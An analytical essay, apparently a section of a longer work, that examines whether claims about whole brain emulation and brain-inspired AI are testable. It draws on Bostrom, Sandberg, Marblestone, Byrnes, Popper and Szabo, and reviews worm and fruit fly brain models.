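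Many scientists would reject the hypothesis. Among them, Byrnes lists in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think evolution equipped the cortex with innate modules for particular problems. Others think evolution in effect "pretrained" the cortex, so it can do useful things before the animal has learned anything.

Even if Byrnes is right about learning from scratch, the brain might not run on a few principles. He points out that 50,000 patches of cortex could run 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms and still satisfy his definition. The case for a few principles also requires cortical uniformity, the claim that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this idea popular in neuroscience, while Byrnes says opinions differ but he feels strongly that it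 is basically right.

One of his arguments is that six-layered cortex shades gradually into the older three-layered kind, as it could if both ran the same learning algorithm with different settings. Unrelated algorithms, such as one that sorts lists and one that solves logic problems, have no series of useful algorithms between them. The argument is suggestive, but a gradual change in anatomy need not be a gradual change in algorithm, and nobody knows enough about what either kind of cortex computes to check. Uniformity would at least explain how such similar tissue handles vision, movement and language, since one learning algorithm can acquire very different skills from different inputs.

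### One learning method or many tricks

A cost function measures how badly a system is doing at a task, and learning means changing the system to reduce it. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) proposed that brains learn this way too. Their proposal includes one of the better arguments for a powerful general principle, but also a good argument that a few principles won't be enough.

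The simplest way to improve a network with a million adjustable connections is to nudge one connection, keep the change if the error falls, reverse it if not, and go on to the next. One round takes a million checks. Backpropagation, the standard method in AI, works backwards from the error and calculates in a single sweep how a small change in each connection would affect it. Marblestone and colleagues argued that the brain learns so well that it must have some efficient way of assigning credit and blame across many layers of neurons, though it may not resemble backpropagation in detail.

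They also suggested that evolution separated this learning method from the goals it serves. Improving the shared method would help every region that used it, and changing one region's cost function could improve that region without disturbing the others. AI researchers do something similar when they keep the same training algorithm and change the task. If brains have this division, a discovery about the shared method could be very valuable to engineers.

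But Marblestone and colleagues thought the brain has many cost functions, which differ between regions and change as the animal grows up. A region for recognising faces might first learn to detect two dots above a line, and later learn to tell expressions apart using error signals from regions that process social rewards. They thought the brain also has specialised structures for memory, for directing attention and for choosing actions. They called the brain "a jumble of specialized structures" and explicitly rejected simple unifying theories. Hassabis and colleagues cited them when they wrote that the brain doesn't apply one global optimisation principle to a uniform network.

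So the shared method might be a single discovery, while the rest might require hundreds. Robin Hanson, who defended emulation against Jones, thinks the brain holds many specialised tricks, in which case copying it could be quicker than understanding it. Researchers can hope to work out five tricks individually, but if there are 5,000 and each depends on the others, a scan that captures them all at once looks much more attractive. Marblestone and colleagues started from the same premise but thought engineers should study how the brain combines its tricks, because inventing such a combination from nothing would be very difficult.

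Hanson's argument is weaker for human-level machine intelligence than for copying a person, because a machine needs only the tricks that matter for human jobs. Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse brainstem that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run away. A machine that does accounting would not need such a circuit. Engineers can also replace a trick with their own design, as a pocket calculator replaces mental arithmetic.

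In 2016 Marblestone and colleagues saw no reason to assume that a generic learning method, however powerful, would learn the precise things people need to know in the order they need to know them. Large language models have since learned a great deal mainly by predicting text, which is some evidence that machines can get far with one generic goal. It is weaker evidence about brains, because infants don't learn from billions of pages written by other people.

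### Whether emulation research would spill over

Bostrom predicted in The Conversation that emulation efforts would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a distorted, roughly human mind. He gave no reasons there, but one plausible reason is that an emulation needs all its necessary parts to work together. If researchers need to understand a hundred things about neurons and have worked out ninety, they still have no emulation. An AI developer could use any of the ninety and fill the gaps with ordinary engineering, such as training a network to do what the missing parts did.

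Grace and Christiano debated a version of this under Grace's summary of Bostrom's book. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Grace compared emulation to stealing nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation had locked in a box nearby. Years of progress in lock-picking would yield no nanotechnology until the box opened. If emulation is like this, little would spill over before it succeeds.

Christiano replied that there is a continuum between copying a brain in detail and inferring useful principles from it. He argued that growing understanding could make emulations cheaper to run, reproduce particular human abilities or suggest ideas for other kinds of AI, all before a full copy was affordable. He added that people could normally make a rough version of an animal's ability before they understood it well enough to copy it exactly. Grace accepted the continuum but still expected a jump over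 much of it, wherever copying contributed a large part of the result. She suggested that a better analogy would have many locked boxes, which people open with a mix of lock-picking and knowledge of nanotechnology.

Bostrom's prediction is in some tension with his claim that emulation needs no deep theoretical breakthrough. A project that can succeed by scanning and copying may discover few principles along the way, and if it has to discover many, emulation depends on theory more than its supporters suggest. Both claims can be true if emulation researchers produce the data and others find the principles in it.

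Marblestone and colleagues describe how brain mapping could inform AI design. They wanted large-scale brain maps to find out how the brain optimises, where its training signals come from and which structures constrain its learning. In the fruit fly, they report, twenty types of dopamine neuron connect to distinct compartments of the mushroom body, where they train distinct classifiers for odours. A map that showed many separate training signals in the human cortex would be useful even to an AI designer with no interest in brain emulation. The spillover argument is plausible in this form, but the amount of spillover depends on how easily people can extract principles from a map.

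### Five things to borrow

The "elements cribbed from biology" in Bostrom's description could be of several kinds, and engineers have tried at least five.

Some researchers copy the brain's hardware design, as Mahowald did in her silicon retina, mainly to save energy. Marblestone and colleagues also looked to the brain for ideas about efficient machines, because the brain learns well despite slow parts and random molecular fluctuations.

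The unit of computation is another candidate. Most artificial networks pass continuous numbers between their units, whereas neurons mostly send spikes. Chris Eliasmith and colleagues built Spaun, a model brain made of spiking neurons that performs several simple tasks. Marblestone and colleagues explain that its designers separately calculated the connection strengths each block of neurons needed to perform a chosen function, then joined the blocks. Spaun therefore has brain-like units, but most of its wiring did not come from brain-like learning.

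Other researchers are trying to identify the brain's learning rule. Backpropagation normally sends errors backwards through connections that exactly match the forward ones, but mammalian brains don't have such matching pairs. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the backward connections with fixed random ones, a method called feedback alignment. The network still learned, because its forward connections gradually adjusted until the random feedback carried useful corrections. According to Marblestone and colleagues, the theory predicts that a brain's feedback connections mostly match its forward ones in sign (whether they excite or inhibit) but not necessarily in strength. A good enough wiring map could test this prediction.

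Classic theories of human working memory separate a central controller from the stores that hold information. Alex Graves and colleagues used the same division in their differentiable neural computer, in which a neural network, trained by conventional methods, learns to read from and write to a separate memory. Hassabis and colleagues report that it could find the shortest path through something like a subway map, which earlier networks that combined control and storage could not do.

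Finally, an engineer can give an AI the same problem the brain solves and leave the method open. Byrnes thinks innate drives work as the brain's reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. He also thinks compassion and a sense of justice come from this function, directly or indirectly. MuZero, a program that learns to plan, would behave randomly forever if its reward were always zero, and it would never start fighting for justice. He therefore wants researchers to reverse-engineer human social instincts and to study which reward functions would make a brain-like AI care about people, which nobody yet knows.

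Success with one of these borrowings is little evidence for the others. A useful memory architecture, for instance, doesn't show that spikes matter. Inconsistent use of the term "neuromorphic" makes the problem worse. Hassabis and colleagues excluded neuromorphic computing from their approach because it imitates the details of neural circuits. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, uses "neuromorphic AGI" for human-level AI based loosely on the brain's principles, and distinguishes it from both emulation and AI built from the ground up. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies "neuromorphic AI" to coarse-grained software simulations of natural brains, which Eth would presumably place much nearer to emulation.

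### Whether deep learning counts

DeepMind's deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari video games, uses all three of Bostrom's known principles (a neural network, reinforcement learning and hierarchical perception). It passes the pixels on the screen through successive layers of artificial neurons, which detect increasingly complex features. The last layer estimates the future score for each possible joystick action. The program usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, observes the score and adjusts its connections by a form of temporal-difference learning.

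The program also applies a fourth principle from neuroscience by storing past experiences and training on them again later, a technique called experience replay. Hassabis and colleagues say the technique was directly inspired by theories of how the hippocampus replays recent events to the rest of the brain.

The deep Q-network played many games at an expert level, but it could not have done most human jobs. The principles on Bostrom's list, plus one more, were therefore not enough for human-level intelligence in a program of that size. This doesn't refute Bostrom, because he allowed for a few more principles. We also can't tell whether the program lacked principles or just needed to be larger and have training on more of the world. In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues listed areas where AI still fell short of people, including intuitive physics, learning from a few examples, transferring knowledge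 to new situations and planning. Nobody could have said how many principles each of these abilities would require.

Today's large language models also meet Bostrom's description, at least loosely. They are neural networks with many layers, and developers commonly train them further with reinforcement learning. If those three features make a system neuromorphic, developers are already well along this route. Whether these models should count as neuromorphic depends on which features one cares about.

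| Borrowed element | Does a typical large neural network have it? |
|---|---|
| Hardware | No. It runs on ordinary digital processors. |
| Unit | Only loosely. Its units add up inputs but exchange numbers, not spikes. |
| Learning rule | Unsettled. It uses backpropagation, and the brain may or may not do something equivalent. |
| Architecture | Partly. Layers and attention have precedents in neuroscience. |
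| Problem | Mostly not. Its designers set a few goals from outside, while Marblestone and colleagues think brains generate many of their own. |

Experts give different accounts of how much AI's ideas owe to neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues argue that deep learning and reinforcement learning both came from ideas in neuroscience, and that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to appreciate what backpropagation meant for intelligence. Marblestone and colleagues agree that neuroscience inspired the original neural networks, but add that the mathematics of efficient optimisation guided many of the major later developments, which have "little obvious connection to neuroscience".

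Part of the disagreement is about what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues define it to include psychology and any study of the behaviour that brains produce. Their definition covers temporal-difference learning, although it came from watching animals learn and not from examining their brains. They are arguing that neuroscience matters to AI, which gives them a reason to prefer a broad definition. But they concede that neuroscience has rarely given AI a complete solution, and has more often raised a useful question or provided a first hint of a mechanism.

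Byrnes defines brain-like AI much more narrowly. He thinks the brain runs a version of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns how its actions change the world and uses that knowledge to plan for reward. Large language models, in his view, get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human writing, and he calls them and reinforcement-learning agents "profoundly different algorithm classes". He expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it could be sooner or later.

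He says that brain-like algorithms can "by definition" do every intelligent thing that people can do, alone or in groups. If so, a system that used every principle neuroscientists had discovered and still fell short would not be brain-like, and its failure would be no evidence against the route. Hassabis and colleagues use the term more broadly, so almost any success of deep learning can count as evidence for the route, including successes that owed very little to the brain.

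## What makes a claim about a route refutable

A claim is refutable if some possible observation would show it to be false. Karl Popper thought this set scientific theories apart from other kinds, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his favourite contrast, between Einstein's general theory of relativity and Freud's psychoanalysis. General relativity and Newton's mechanics predict different amounts of bending for starlight that passes close to the sun, so when Arthur Eddington measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, at least one of the two theories had to be wrong. Popper thought no behaviour could count against psychoanalysis. A Freudian could use a repressed desire to explain why one man drowns a child, and the successful redirection of the same desire to explain why another dives in to save the child.

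Popper didn't regard irrefutable claims as meaningless, and he thought people could sometimes make them testable later. Many claims about emulation and neuromorphic AI are very hard to refute as usually stated, but more careful wording would make them much easier to refute.

### Falsifiable design

Popper's examples are theories about the existing world, whereas the two routes are technologies that nobody has finished building. The computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed a standard for such technologies in a blog post, *Falsifiable design* (Szabo, 2007). He complained that engineers ask futurists for a description they could build from today, which futurists can't give, and that futurists answer instead that their design is consistent with the laws of physics. Szabo thought consistency with physical laws was enough in computer science and in the simplest parts of physics, but almost nowhere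 else.

Szabo started from patent law, which requires an inventor to describe an invention well enough for another engineer in the field to build it without first running a research project. The description must be much more detailed in chemistry and biology, where results are harder to predict, than in software or mechanical engineering. Szabo suggested relaxing the rule for distant technologies. The designer need not know how to build the thing, but must list every assumption that no laboratory has tested and describe a series of experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. If the experiments succeeded, they would lead towards a working invention, and if they failed, they would show that the design probably can't work. Szabo thought that nobody should base an important decision on a design that lacked such a list.

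The standard is easier to meet when the uncertainty is concentrated in one place. Szabo thought Eric Drexler's proposed molecular machines involved one big unknown in chemistry, along with mechanical and software engineering that people understood fairly well. A reader of the post cited Robert Zubrin's plan for a Mars mission, in which the part that looked riskiest, making fuel for the return journey, was easy to test separately. Emulation is a harder case because it has several main unknowns, all in biology.

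### How the two proposals measure up

Sandberg and Bostrom quoted Szabo's standard in the introduction to their 2008 roadmap and set out to meet it. They listed their assumptions and the main uncertainties, and described experiments to address several of those uncertainties.

One uncertainty is whether the brain has a level below which modellers can ignore the details. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed modelling small parts of nervous systems at different resolutions and comparing each model with the real tissue. If a coarse model behaved like the tissue, modellers could ignore at least the detail finer than that model's resolution in that part of the brain. Researchers could also build the most detailed model they can run, then alter it until its behaviour noticeably changed. To learn how much a scan reveals about function, they could scan tissue whose function they already knew and try to infer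 that function from the images. To test the software that traces wiring, they could give it virtual slices of artificial neurons grown by a program called NETMORPH and check the result against the known connections.

Sandberg and Bostrom also rated thirteen possible complications by how likely an emulation is to need them and how hard they would be to include. This is close to the "map of the uncertainties" that Szabo asked for, but the pattern is suspiciously convenient for emulation, since all four complications rated likely or very likely are minor problems, and everything rated a profound problem is also rated very unlikely. The ratings may be right, but they were informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not specify in the table what observation would move glial cells, for example, from "possible" to "very likely".

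The roadmap is weakest on what should count as failure. It gives no figure for how closely a model must match the tissue, no limit on the number of attempts at one level, and no result that should make a funder stop. Sandberg and Bostrom expected to learn about scale separation partly by trial and error, and they suggested that attempts at emulation would themselves test assumptions such as computability. They are right, but a test that requires most of the project comes late. Szabo wanted designs to "fail early", before anybody had spent much on them. The roadmap does well at listing untested assumptions and moderately well at proposing experiments, but Sandberg and Bostrom hardly ever state what they would conclude if an experiment failed.

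Bostrom's 2014 account of neuromorphic AI, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, meets almost none of the standard. He named three known features of the brain and guessed that a few principles might remain undiscovered. He didn't list his untested assumptions, but he made at least two, that engineers can separate the brain's principles from its biological details and that only a few of the missing principles matter. He proposed no experiment to test either. The comparison is rather unfair, since the roadmap runs to more than a hundred pages and his account is a few sentences in an article for the general public. Still, a reader deciding whether to fund the route would learn very little from those sentences about how it might fail.

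### Claims with no deadline

Popper pointed out that nobody can refute the statement "unicorns exist", because there could always be a unicorn somewhere people haven't searched. "People can emulate a human brain" has the same form, except that the search is through time. One success would prove it, but fifty years of failure would not refute it, because a later attempt could still succeed.

A deadline makes a prediction easier to refute. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, Edward Moore Geist (2015) recalls that the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion by 1967. Computers didn't reach that milestone until the late 1990s, so the prediction was false, though it would have turned out true without the date. The missed deadline was good evidence that Simon and Newell had misjudged the speed of progress, but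 very poor evidence that computers could never do it.

Bostrom's article gives no deadline for either route. He also wrote in The Conversation that he had no strong opinion about how long human-level machine intelligence would take. He qualifies some of his claims with "probably", which makes them even harder to refute. If emulation research never contributed anything to neuromorphic AI, that would count against his prediction of a spillover but wouldn't refute it, because improbable outcomes can happen even when a forecaster has judged the odds correctly. Claims about order are easier to refute, because "emulation will come first" is false as soon as another route reaches human-level machine intelligence first.

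### Failures with too many suspects

Scientists rarely test a theory by itself. Its predictions also depend on the instruments, the data and other theories, so when a prediction fails, any of these may be at fault instead of the theory. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine.

A failed emulation could have an unusually large number of causes. Sandberg and Bostrom name twenty capabilities that a project needs, from preserving the tissue to simulating an environment. Suppose each had an independent 1% chance of ruining the result. The chance that all twenty worked would be 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%, so a project with a correct theory of the brain would still fail about 18% of the time. Early projects would presumably have much higher error rates.

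When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to blame something other than the theory. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws seemed to require. Astronomers kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it must be. Observers found Neptune in 1846. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper accepted such explanations because they lead to new predictions that could also fail, but he objected to explanations that lead to none. His example was Marxists who blamed counter-revolutionaries for the survival of capitalism without identifying the actions responsible.

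The same distinction applies to a failed emulation. Suppose a model of a fly's brain doesn't turn towards an odour that attracts the fly, and the modellers say their software missed small synapses in one region. Other researchers can scan that region again at higher resolution and may find that the software missed nothing, whereas they would have nothing specific to check if the modellers said only that the data weren't good enough.

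When a neuromorphic AI program performs poorly, its designers can blame its size, training data or settings rather than its brain-inspired design, as they could with the Atari-playing program described earlier.

### Levels that move

Someone who accepts that the data were good can still say that a failed emulation was too coarse, because the list has eleven levels of detail and there is nearly always a finer one to try.

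However, a finer level of emulation needs more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain at level 4, where the model represents spikes, would need 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. Level 5, which adds currents and voltages in parts of each cell, would need 10<sup>22</sup>. They also projected the year when a million dollars would buy enough computing power. Moving from level 4 to level 5 changes that year from 2019 to 2033 on their faster trend, based on the price of supercomputers, and from 2042 to 2068 on their slower trend, for ordinary computers. If the model had to follow individual molecules, the dates would be 2111 and 2201. A supporter can defend the claim that emulation is feasible by moving down several levels, but must then give up any forecast that relied on the coarser one.

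Popper accepted a change that rescues a theory from a failed test only if the change makes the theory more testable. "The model needs more detail" doesn't meet that standard, but "the model needs calcium currents in these cells, and with them it will learn the odour" does, because it makes a specific prediction. Supporters of neuromorphic AI can likewise explain a failure by saying that the system needs more principles. Bostrom set no limit on how many principles count as "a few more", so a system with three extra principles could fail, and then one with six, without refuting his claim.

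### Success defined afterwards

The roadmap's levels of success are useful because a team can choose one before it starts. Sandberg and Bostrom also emphasised that a successful emulation need not predict every detail of the original's behaviour, only its "computationally relevant functionality". This is reasonable, since a noisy brain never behaves exactly the same way twice, but it becomes a problem if the team decides which functions are relevant after seeing which ones the model got right.

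Suppose a team compares a useless model with an animal on ten independent behaviours, and the model has a 5% chance of matching each by luck. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. If the team can then call the matching behaviour the important one, a useless model will often look like a partial success. Genuine matches can also mislead, because models with different internal settings can fit the same recordings.

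In claims about neuromorphic AI, the meanings of both "neuromorphic" and "human-level" can shift. Someone who decides only after seeing the results how closely a system must follow the brain to count as neuromorphic can include every success and exclude every failure. The definition of human-level machine intelligence is more precise but still open to interpretation. "Most human professions" could mean most job titles or the jobs that most people have. The "typical human" could be someone who already does the job or someone chosen at random, who would probably lack the training for a job such as surgery.

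### How far a failure should change one's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the obstacles combine. Suppose a neuroscientist gives a 30% chance that a level 4 model is detailed enough for emulation, 30% that emulation needs level 5, 20% that it needs level 6, 10% that it needs something deeper, and 10% that no level works. Suppose also that a model with too little detail always fails, and that a model with enough detail still fails 20% of the time because of bad data, independently on each attempt.

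A team builds a level 4 model and it fails. To update the probability of each hypothesis, one multiplies it by the chance of failure if that hypothesis were true, then divides by the sum of these products. If level 4 were enough, the chance of failure was 20%, so the product for that hypothesis is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. Failure was certain under the other hypotheses, so their products equal their original probabilities, which total 0.70. The sum is therefore 0.76, and the probability that no level works rises from 10% to 0.10 / 0.76, or 13%.

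Suppose the models at levels 5 and 6 then fail too. If level 4 is enough, all three models were detailed enough but had bad data, which gives 0.30 × 0.20<sup>3</sup> = 0.0024. For level 5 the figure is 0.30 × 0.20<sup>2</sup> = 0.012, and for level 6 it is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. The last two hypotheses still have 0.10 each. Dividing each figure by their new total of 0.2544 gives the right-hand column.

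| Hypothesis | Before any test | After a failure at level 4 | After failures at levels 4, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 is enough | 30% | 8% | 1% |
| Level 5 is needed | 30% | 39% | 5% |
| Level 6 is needed | 20% | 26% | 16% |
| Something deeper is needed | 10% | 13% | 39% |
| No level works | 10% | 13% | 39% |

So one failure hardly affects the view that emulation is impossible. Repeating the experiment at level 4 wouldn't help much, because even an endless run of failures there would raise the probability of "no level works" only to 0.10 / 0.70, or 14%. One failure at each of three levels raises it to 39%, but "something deeper" rises to the same figure, since both hypotheses predicted every failure. With perfect data they would each reach 50% and stay there, because only a test of a deeper model could distinguish between them.

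The assumption that data errors are independent also matters, because three failures from one brain are much weaker evidence than three failures from three different brains. If the team built all three models from the same scan, and that scan had a 20% chance of being bad, the three failures would raise the probability that no level works to only 28%.

But the same results are strong evidence against the narrower claim that some level from 4 to 6 would be enough, which was roughly the consensus at the Oxford workshop. The neuroscientist gave that claim an 80% chance before the tests and gives it 21% afterwards. A funder paying for emulation at those levels would have good reason to stop, even though nobody could say whether emulation was impossible. A success would be far more decisive. In the example, a model without enough detail never works, so one success at level 4 would rule out the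 possibility that no level works. Real tests can pass bad models, so how much a success proves depends on how strict the test was.

### What Bostrom's critics objected to

Some critics have accused Bostrom of vagueness in his book *Superintelligence*, but many of their objections are about something else. Geist, then a nuclear security fellow at Stanford with a doctorate in history, reviewed the book for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He mainly disputed the idea that a machine could rapidly improve itself until it far surpassed people. He argued that a machine could not become vastly cleverer just by refining its methods of inference, because AI researchers had found in the 1970s that a reasoning program's power came mostly from its knowledge. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had also shown that even simple-looking ways of representing knowledge could make a query take exponentially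 long in the worst case, so adding knowledge could make a machine slower.

These arguments concern superintelligence and don't count against either route to human-level machine intelligence. Geist wrote that the technical hurdles he described "pose no barrier to the creation of human-level AI". His two complaints about vagueness also concern machines far beyond human level. He called Bostrom "surprisingly agnostic" about what form a superintelligence might take, and he found few hints about how it would get around the computational limits that rule out a perfect reasoner.

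Geist's history contains a warning for neuromorphic AI. He recalls that the founders of AI expected a few fundamental insights to make machines smarter than people within a few decades. Simon and Newell hoped their General Problem Solver embodied such an insight. Given enough computing resources, it could solve any fully specified symbolic problem, but it was bad at practical problems, which are seldom fully specified. The brain may still rely on a few powerful principles, but this example shows how easily "a few" can turn out to be wrong, and that a working program can reveal the mistake.

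Another reviewer, a machine-learning researcher, complained that the book never defines intelligence, which makes it hard to judge claims about machines having more of it. The complaint is fair, but it matters less for human-level machine intelligence, which Bostrom defined in terms of jobs. The reviewer also objected to superintelligence on the grounds that predictions about a complicated world soon become useless, however intelligent the predictor is. Finally, he doubted that anyone could emulate a brain without understanding it, since modellers must decide which biological details to leave out. This objection to emulation is substantive, and someone could refute it by building a working emulation without being able to explain how the copied brain produces intelligence.

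### Replies to the charge of vagueness

A defender of Bostrom can say that he was arguing for a possibility, which doesn't require a timetable. To answer the claim that machines will never match people, it is enough to describe a route that nothing seems to block. Having several routes helps, because all of them would have to fail. Grace's summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* includes the point that multiple paths make it more likely that people will reach human-level machine intelligence.

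This reply is sound but limited. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that human-level machine intelligence is "very likely to be developed" if science and technology continue to progress, which is a stronger claim than that it is possible. He was writing about machines of every kind, so his claim doesn't support either brain-based route in particular. Someone who accepts only that emulation is possible has no reason yet to expect it this century or to prefer it to other routes.

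A vague claim can also be an honest report of ignorance. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review replying to some of the book's critics, Miles Brundage called the book "highly tentative and caveated" in important respects and thought this appropriate while research on long-term AI safety was at an early stage. He was discussing sudden leaps in machine intelligence, but the argument also applies to the brain's missing principles, because "perhaps a few" is a better answer than "four" if nobody knows how many there are.

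However, people can state precisely how uncertain they are. Bostrom could have given an 80% chance that the number of missing principles was between one and thirty. A critic could then have asked why the upper limit wasn't three hundred, and neuroscientists could have compared the range with what they found. Szabo thought that well-defined uncertain claims might suit prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes. He also warned that people have less incentive to bet on distant events and that if participants know very little, the market will reflect their ignorance. Similarly, giving a probability for a claim about these routes makes the claim easier to check but doesn't mean that anybody knows more.

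Vague claims can also become testable as a subject develops. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought that Copernicus's sun-centred universe at first made no prediction that could have refuted it, and that later astronomers found ways to test it. This is the best of the three replies, but it depends on someone working out how to test the claim.

### Two claims made testable

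One claim about brain emulation is that a scan, models of the neuron types and a big enough computer will produce a working copy of a brain. This claim has no date, level of detail or measure of success. The following version, for a small animal, is testable, though its date and numbers are only illustrations.

By the end of 2035, a team will train twenty fruit flies, each to avoid one of two odours chosen by coin toss, and then scan their brains. Modellers who don't know which odour each fly learned to avoid will build a level 5 model of each brain, basing any differences between the models only on the scans. Given a choice between the odours, at least sixteen of the twenty models will each avoid the one its fly learned to avoid.

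Models that guessed would do this well only about 0.6% of the time. To stop anyone from blaming the data afterwards, the team would first have to recover known wiring from test tissue with an agreed error rate. Twenty living flies given the same training would also have to reach this score, to rule out weak training as the cause of a failure. If the models then failed, the claim would be false. Someone could still argue that level 6 would work, but that would be a new claim and need its own date. If the models passed, they would show that a scan can capture at least one learned memory in a fly, but whether this could scale up to a human would remain open.

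For neuromorphic AI, the claim that engineers need only a few more of the brain's basic principles would be testable if its supporters published a list of at most five, each taken from brain research, before anyone built the system, and then made two predictions. The first is that by the end of 2035, a system combining these principles with neural networks, reinforcement learning and hierarchical perception will do at least 60 of 100 professions, drawn at random from a national list of occupations, as well as the median worker in each. Sixty is a safer threshold than 51 because a random sample of 100 can easily be off by several points. The second is that a system with the same computing power and training data, but without the listed principles, will manage at least 20 fewer professions.

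If neither system reached 60, the claim would be false, and adding a sixth principle afterwards wouldn't make it true. If both reached 60 but the first beat the second by fewer than 20 professions, the claim would also be false as worded, because the five principles would not have made the predicted difference. The three features Bostrom already knew about, together with ordinary engineering, would have been enough to reach 60. Supporters would have to decide in advance whether to count that result as a success for neuromorphic AI.

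## Models of worm, fish and fly brains

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate immediately. Several teams have tried since. One built a simulated worm that zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Another modelled almost the whole fly brain, and its model predicts fairly well which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. But in October 2025 Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, still thought that no brain model was fully accurate biologically.

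### The minimum for an emulation

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for the least they would accept as an emulation, but they have published two versions of the requirements. A table in their full 2025 review, which Schons led, applies the term to the demanding list described earlier, which includes multi-compartment neurons. The version on the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), is much less demanding. It requires a model to cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, represent different cell types, use at least point neurons and work at the timescale of spikes.

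Schons gives nearly the same demanding list in his guide, but he calls it "biologically faithful" emulation and adds a virtual body. The website's version is therefore probably the intended minimum, and a model of point neurons can meet it.

No animal model meets the demanding list. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them. A fly model of 127,400 point neurons, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to meeting the easier list. A fly's brain has an estimated 130,000 to 140,000 neurons, so the model covers about 91% to 98% of them. That meets the 90% threshold for a "whole brain" in the full review, but may not meet the 95% threshold on the website. The model's neurons differ only in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons, so it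 arguably fails the requirement for cell types. The most detailed worm model has much more realistic neurons, but includes only 136 of the worm's 300 or so.

### What a wiring map costs

Only worms and fruit flies have complete connectomes so far. Several teams have imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish at synaptic resolution, but people are still correcting the software's tracing of neurons.

Mapping has become far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Most of the human labour goes into tracing each neuron through thousands of images. In 2018, tracing an average fly neuron took a person 11.2 hours. For FlyWire, the fly connectome that Shiu and colleagues used, software traced the neurons first and people then corrected its mistakes. The corrections took about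 19 minutes per neuron, and the whole job still took 33 person-years.

Mapping a fly brain at $100 a neuron would cost about $14 million. Schons puts the cost for mice at more than $1,000 a neuron, so mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost over $70 billion. No existing connectome has molecular labels, which would help to show what receptors and ion channels each cell has.

### The worm

Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. Critics of emulation reasonably complain about this, but the diagram contained much less than a modeller needs.

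John White and colleagues spent about 15 years on the worm's wiring diagram, tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed electron micrographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Their diagram combined images from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male, so it does not show the wiring of any single worm. Worms also differ more than people once assumed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age.

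A more serious problem is that the diagram doesn't show how the neurons behave. Measuring this directly requires cutting open the worm's tough outer layer, holding the animal still and attaching an electrode to one cell at a time, so good measurements exist for only a few neurons. Most worm neurons don't seem to fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, so the usual point neuron model, which has a firing threshold, is wrong for them. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that can act between cells with no synapse connecting them. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included these.

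OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, tried to simulate the whole worm. Its members combined the worm's wiring diagram with models of its ion channels, muscles and surrounding fluid. Where nobody had measured a channel in the worm, they borrowed values from similar channels in other species. By 2018 the simulated worm could crawl, and the team compared its movements with those of real worms. But signals passed only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm couldn't sense its surroundings and respond. Following chemicals, seeking a preferred temperature and learning all remained goals.

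BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, connects a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body and environment. Its 136 neurons have many small compartments and 14 types of ion channel. They drive a soft body with 96 muscles, and the body's movement through the environment changes the neurons' sensory input. Zhao and colleagues checked five of their neuron models against electrode recordings, then set the parameters of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions.

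The team adjusted the strengths of the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, rather than taking them from the connectome. The correlations between pairs of neurons then matched the recorded ones with a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because of this tuning, the error mainly measures how well the model fits the data and only weakly tests its predictions.

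Zhao and colleagues also removed all the synapses or gap junctions from the model and found that it moved forward less well. This is limited evidence that the specific wiring matters, because almost any controller works badly with its parts disconnected. A better test would keep the same number of connections and shuffle which neurons they join.

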